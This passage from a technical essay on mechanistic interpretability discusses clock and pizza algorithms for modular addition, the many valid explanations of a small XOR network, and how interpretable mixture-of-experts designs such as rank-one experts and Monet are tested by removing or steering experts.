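where $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers, or a multiple of it.

In the "pizza" procedure, the network averages the two numbers' points on the circle and works out which line through the centre of the circle the midpoint lies on. On an ordinary 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies towards 3, and the midpoint of 8 and 10 lies towards 9. Both are on the line from 3 to 9, and both pairs add up to 6 on the clock. The score is now

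$$\bigl|\cos\bigl(w(a-b)/2\bigr)\bigr|\,\cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr)$$

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. For the answer 6, it is 0.87 for 2 and 4, 0.5 for 1 and 5, and zero for 0 and 6, whose midpoint is the centre. A pizza network's confidence is therefore lower when the two numbers are far apart on the circle, while a clock network's is not.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to distinguish the procedures. In a network with fixed attention, the score for the right answer depended strongly on the difference between the numbers. When they kept only one of the network's circles, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in its logits and the clock formula explained 75 per cent. The network was right on 32.8 per cent of the sums with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on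 the others. The circles partly compensate for one another, so the accuracy lost by removing one depends on which others remain.

Networks with strong attention tended to use the clock, while those with weak attention or greater width tended to use the pizza. Zhong and colleagues explain that attention can multiply two quantities, as the clock requires, whereas the simple neurons in these networks can more easily compute absolute values. Mixtral's neurons can multiply, so this argument gives no reason to expect pizzas inside its experts, but it doesn't show that they contain clocks either. Only about a third of the one-layer networks, and between 6 and 12 per cent of the deeper ones, arranged the numbers in circles. The study left the other networks largely unexplained.

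A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), argues that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. In both, each group of neurons responds most strongly to roughly evenly spaced numbers, such as every fourth number, and the spacing differs between groups. Adding the groups' outputs singles out the answer that fits them all, much as remainders after division by 3 and 5 together identify any number from 0 to 14.

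Both accounts can be correct because they describe the networks at different levels. The shared algorithm explains why several groups of neurons are necessary. The finer account predicts which sums a damaged pizza network will get wrong, and someone repairing the network needs that prediction.

### Many explanations of one network

The clock and pizza algorithms belong to different networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether a single network has only one explanation that passes the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network is small enough that every possible circuit in it can be listed.

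A search for circuits that still compute XOR when everything else is removed found 85. Reading each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate gave an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit. For example, a neuron whose value is the sum of the two inputs can be 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if any value above zero counts as "on", and AND if only 2 does. When several neurons each have a few possible readings, these multiply into hundreds of combinations.

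They also used causal abstraction to test two candidate procedures for XOR. Both passed perfectly, with 159 successful ways of matching their steps to the neurons. Together, the two searches produced more than 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

As Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of readings, but only up to about four gates. The researchers also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

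These totals overstate how many different procedures the network could be using, because two circuits count as separate even if they differ by a single connection. XOR is also an easy test for a circuit to pass, even with some noise in the inputs, because it has only four combinations of inputs, whereas an explanation of addition has to fit thousands of sums.

Some of the variety may also be real, because a network can contain several circuits that each perform the task alone, just as a model can contain two backup experts. In that case, the mistake would be to call one of them "the circuit". Multiple interpretations of a single circuit are a more serious problem, because they give different accounts of what the same neurons do.

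### Whether an explanation has to be unique

One of several replies that Méloux and colleagues discuss is that an explanation only has to predict what a model will do and help people control it. They cite the defenders of distributed alignment search, who answered Makelov and colleagues' objection by pointing out that the method's results can still be used to predict and control the model's behaviour. In physics, too, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but give the same predictions.

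*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets a higher standard by defining mechanistic explanations as ones that describe what is really in the network, trace causes step by step, and can be refuted. An account that is only useful for prediction may be a good rule of thumb without being well supported as a description of the network.

The disagreement matters less once the intended use is clear. If two explanations predict the same result for every change an engineer might make, the engineer can use either. The table and the rule from the theory section are therefore interchangeable for an engineer who only deletes whole experts, but not for one who edits neurons.

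Méloux and colleagues suggest that those who want a single explanation could apply a stricter test, requiring it to account for every part of the network and give a causal reason for leaving any out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, since that would mean rejecting a completely different explanation because it has one extra neuron. They accept that large language models may behave differently from their tiny networks, but argue that somebody needs to show this.

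The tests themselves also involve choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) argues that evidence about circuits does not survive reasonable changes in how researchers analyse it. It cites Miller and colleagues, who found that scores for how well a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour are highly sensitive to seemingly minor details of how the rest of the model is removed. Removing an expert raises the same difficulty, since researchers can do it by zeroing, rescaling or rerouting.

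### Experts with one reading and one writing direction

Another approach is to build the model from parts that need little explanation. Ternovtsii and Bilak did this in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, the study of very small experts mentioned in the section on removal. Their model has eight layers with 1,024 experts each, and every expert is "rank-one":

$$E(x) = \mathrm{Swish}(r \cdot x)\,w$$

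The expert measures how far the token's vector points along one reading direction $r$, and adds a multiple of one writing direction $w$. Leaving out the final rescaling, its direct logit attribution for token $t$ is

$$g\,\mathrm{Swish}(r \cdot x)\,(u_t \cdot w)$$

with $g$ and $u_t$ defined as before. This gives the expert's direct contribution and also shows how the expert produced it. For a Mixtral expert, the same calculation would leave 14,336 neurons to explain.

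Projecting $w$ onto the vocabulary shows which words an expert promotes. One expert in the last layer promotes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and another, two layers earlier, promotes the names of European capitals. Ternovtsii and Bilak then tested such labels by changing experts in the running model.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Switch off one expert on "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" | Probability of "brain" falls from 15.6 to 3.9 per cent |
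| Move tokens' routing towards an expert for time words, on 44 prompts | Median rise of 321 per cent in the probability of time words |
| Replace the writing direction of an expert for places | Place words 46 per cent less probable on relevant prompts, with no change on control prompts |

The last result is the most specific because the intervention changes only one expert's output, whereas moving a token towards an expert can also activate its neighbours. A further test blocked experts for time and places and, as a control, a random expert. Blocking the random expert had no effect, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the router selects only 12 of the 1,024 experts in a layer for each token, so a random expert would rarely have been active. Blocking other experts that were active on the same prompts would be a fairer comparison.

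Ternovtsii and Bilak's inspection of their experts contradicts their description of them as "monosemantic by construction", meaning that each has a single meaning. They judged about 15 per cent of the experts to be clear specialists and 65 per cent to be moderately polysemantic. The rest mostly handled very common tokens or turned one kind of word into another. A single direction can raise the logits of many unrelated words, so an expert may have no simple description even when its formula is completely known.

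The model is also small, with around 80 million parameters, and was trained only on Wikipedia. Its router places tokens and experts in a shared space. With this router, the model had a perplexity of 33.9, compared with 32.8 for a version with an ordinary linear router. Both versions use rank-one experts, so this difference does not show how much using such small experts raises perplexity.

### Monet's 262,144 experts per layer

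Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, used far more experts in larger models, with up to 4.1 billion parameters. Storing 262,144 separate experts in every layer would take too much memory, so they build each one from two halves. In one version, a layer stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and any first half can combine with any second half:

$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b_i) + c_j$$

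$U_i$ and $b_i$ belong to the first half, and $V_j$ and $c_j$ belong to the second. Pairing 512 first halves with 512 second halves gives 262,144 combinations. Another version splits the experts lengthwise.

The examples are impressive. One expert responds to the names of US states, another to "Bay" in "Bay Area", and a third to the same letters in "Bayesian". But Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how well their automatic descriptions fit the experts in general.

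The Monet paper tests specialisation by removing experts. For each of 14 subjects, it selects the experts whose routing probability is at least twice as high for that subject as for any other. Removing them lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 2.7 points in the chosen subject and about 0.2 points in the others. A Monet model with 1.4 billion parameters scores about 35 per cent on MMLU, where guessing scores 25, so the removals took away perhaps a quarter of the model's margin over guessing and left most of its knowledge of the subject in place.

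A version trained on code gave a clearer result. Removing the experts for one programming language lowered the share of problems the model solved in that language within 100 attempts by 9 to 31 percentage points, while its scores in other languages fell by less than 2 points on average. In a separate test, removing 4.1 per cent of experts reduced the probability that the model would continue a toxic prompt with toxic text from 0.93 to 0.77, without lowering its average score on eight ordinary benchmarks.

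These results show that groups of Monet's experts contribute to particular abilities, but not how the experts produce a Python program. The experts also share halves, so they are not fully independent. Blocking one combination of halves affects only that expert, but editing a first half changes all 512 experts that use it.

Park and colleagues trained ordinary dense models on the same amount of text, which makes the loss in performance easier to judge. The table gives average scores on the eight benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompt.

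| Approximate parameters | Dense model | Monet, lengthwise split | Monet, first and second halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 46.3 | 45.3 | 44.6 |
| 1.4 billion | 48.4 | 47.8 | 46.3 |
| 4 billion | 52.0 | 51.1 | 50.3 |

The better version loses about a point. With five worked examples in the prompt, the loss grows to 1.7 points for the largest model. Monet also lacks the main computational saving of a mixture-of-experts model, because it runs all the halves for every token and then multiplies most of the results by zero.

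### A model with one expert per task

*A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* proves that a one-layer model can be constructed with a separate expert for each kind of fact, so that experts and tasks match exactly. Each kind of fact has a few sentence templates, such as "… is in …", and a list of pairs to fill them, such as Paris and France.

One attention head records the template and the position in it, and another records the subject. The router uses only the first head's output, so all sentences about a city's location go to the same expert. Some of that expert's neurons supply the next word of the template, and the others look up the word paired with the subject. An expert that handles 200 pairs and five templates of up to ten words each needs about 250 neurons. The construction explains why removing this expert would destroy exactly one kind of fact.

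The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. In the accompanying experiments on artificial sentences, one-layer models spread each task over several experts, with or without a penalty for uneven use. Tasks and experts matched clearly only when the researchers added a training penalty for sending a token to any expert except the one assigned to its task. Accuracy was about the same with this added penalty as without it, but the penalty required a task label for every token, which ordinary text doesn't have.

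### From single units to groups

Smaller experts are easier to explain one at a time, but there are many more ways for them to work together.

| Unit | Weights in each | Units per layer | Pairs per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral expert | 176 million | 8 | 28 |
| Monet expert (model with 1.4 billion parameters) | About 66,000, shared with others | 262,144 | 34 billion |
| Rank-one expert | 2,048 | 1,024 | 523,776 |

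Knowing what a single rank-one expert contributes is nearly the same as knowing how it works. A researcher still has to find out what the reading direction represents and how later layers use the output, but the computation inside the expert is fully known. The model's abilities, however, now belong to groups of experts. If the 19 neurons of the rule-based adding expert were 19 separate experts, a researcher could describe each of them exactly and still not find one that adds. Researchers would likewise have to work out how the pieces produced by parameter decomposition combine.

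In Monet, an average of 2.2 per cent of experts, or nearly 5,800 per layer, met the test for specialising in a given subject. Even if each had a perfect label, the list of labels would not explain how the model answers a question about chemistry. In the terms of Machamer and colleagues, it would identify the parts of a mechanism but leave out their organisation.

Ternovtsii and Bilak tested steering towards two experts at once. Steering only towards an expert for time words in layer 4 raised the probability of time words by 567 per cent, and steering only towards an expert for numbers in layer 7 raised the probability of number words by 19 per cent. Doing both at once raised them by 513 and 18 per cent, so the effects were nearly additive. When both experts were in layer 4, the effect on time words fell from 567 to 41 per cent. They attribute this drop to their method, which changes the scores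 of every expert in the layer, and not to an overlap between the two experts.

Near-additive effects are encouraging, but promoting time words and promoting numbers do not depend on each other. A harder test would use an answer that requires one expert to use what another has produced, as in the joint case from the theory section.

The rank-one model makes such tests unusually practical. With 12 experts running in a layer, there are only 4,096 combinations, so a researcher could run all of them for a single token and calculate every interaction exactly. Across all eight layers, 96 experts run for each token, which gives about $10^{29}$ combinations. That is too many to run, so the researcher would need a hypothesis about which experts work together and what they compute. Jonas and Kording similarly concluded that they could have searched for adders in the microprocessor if they had known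 it contained them.
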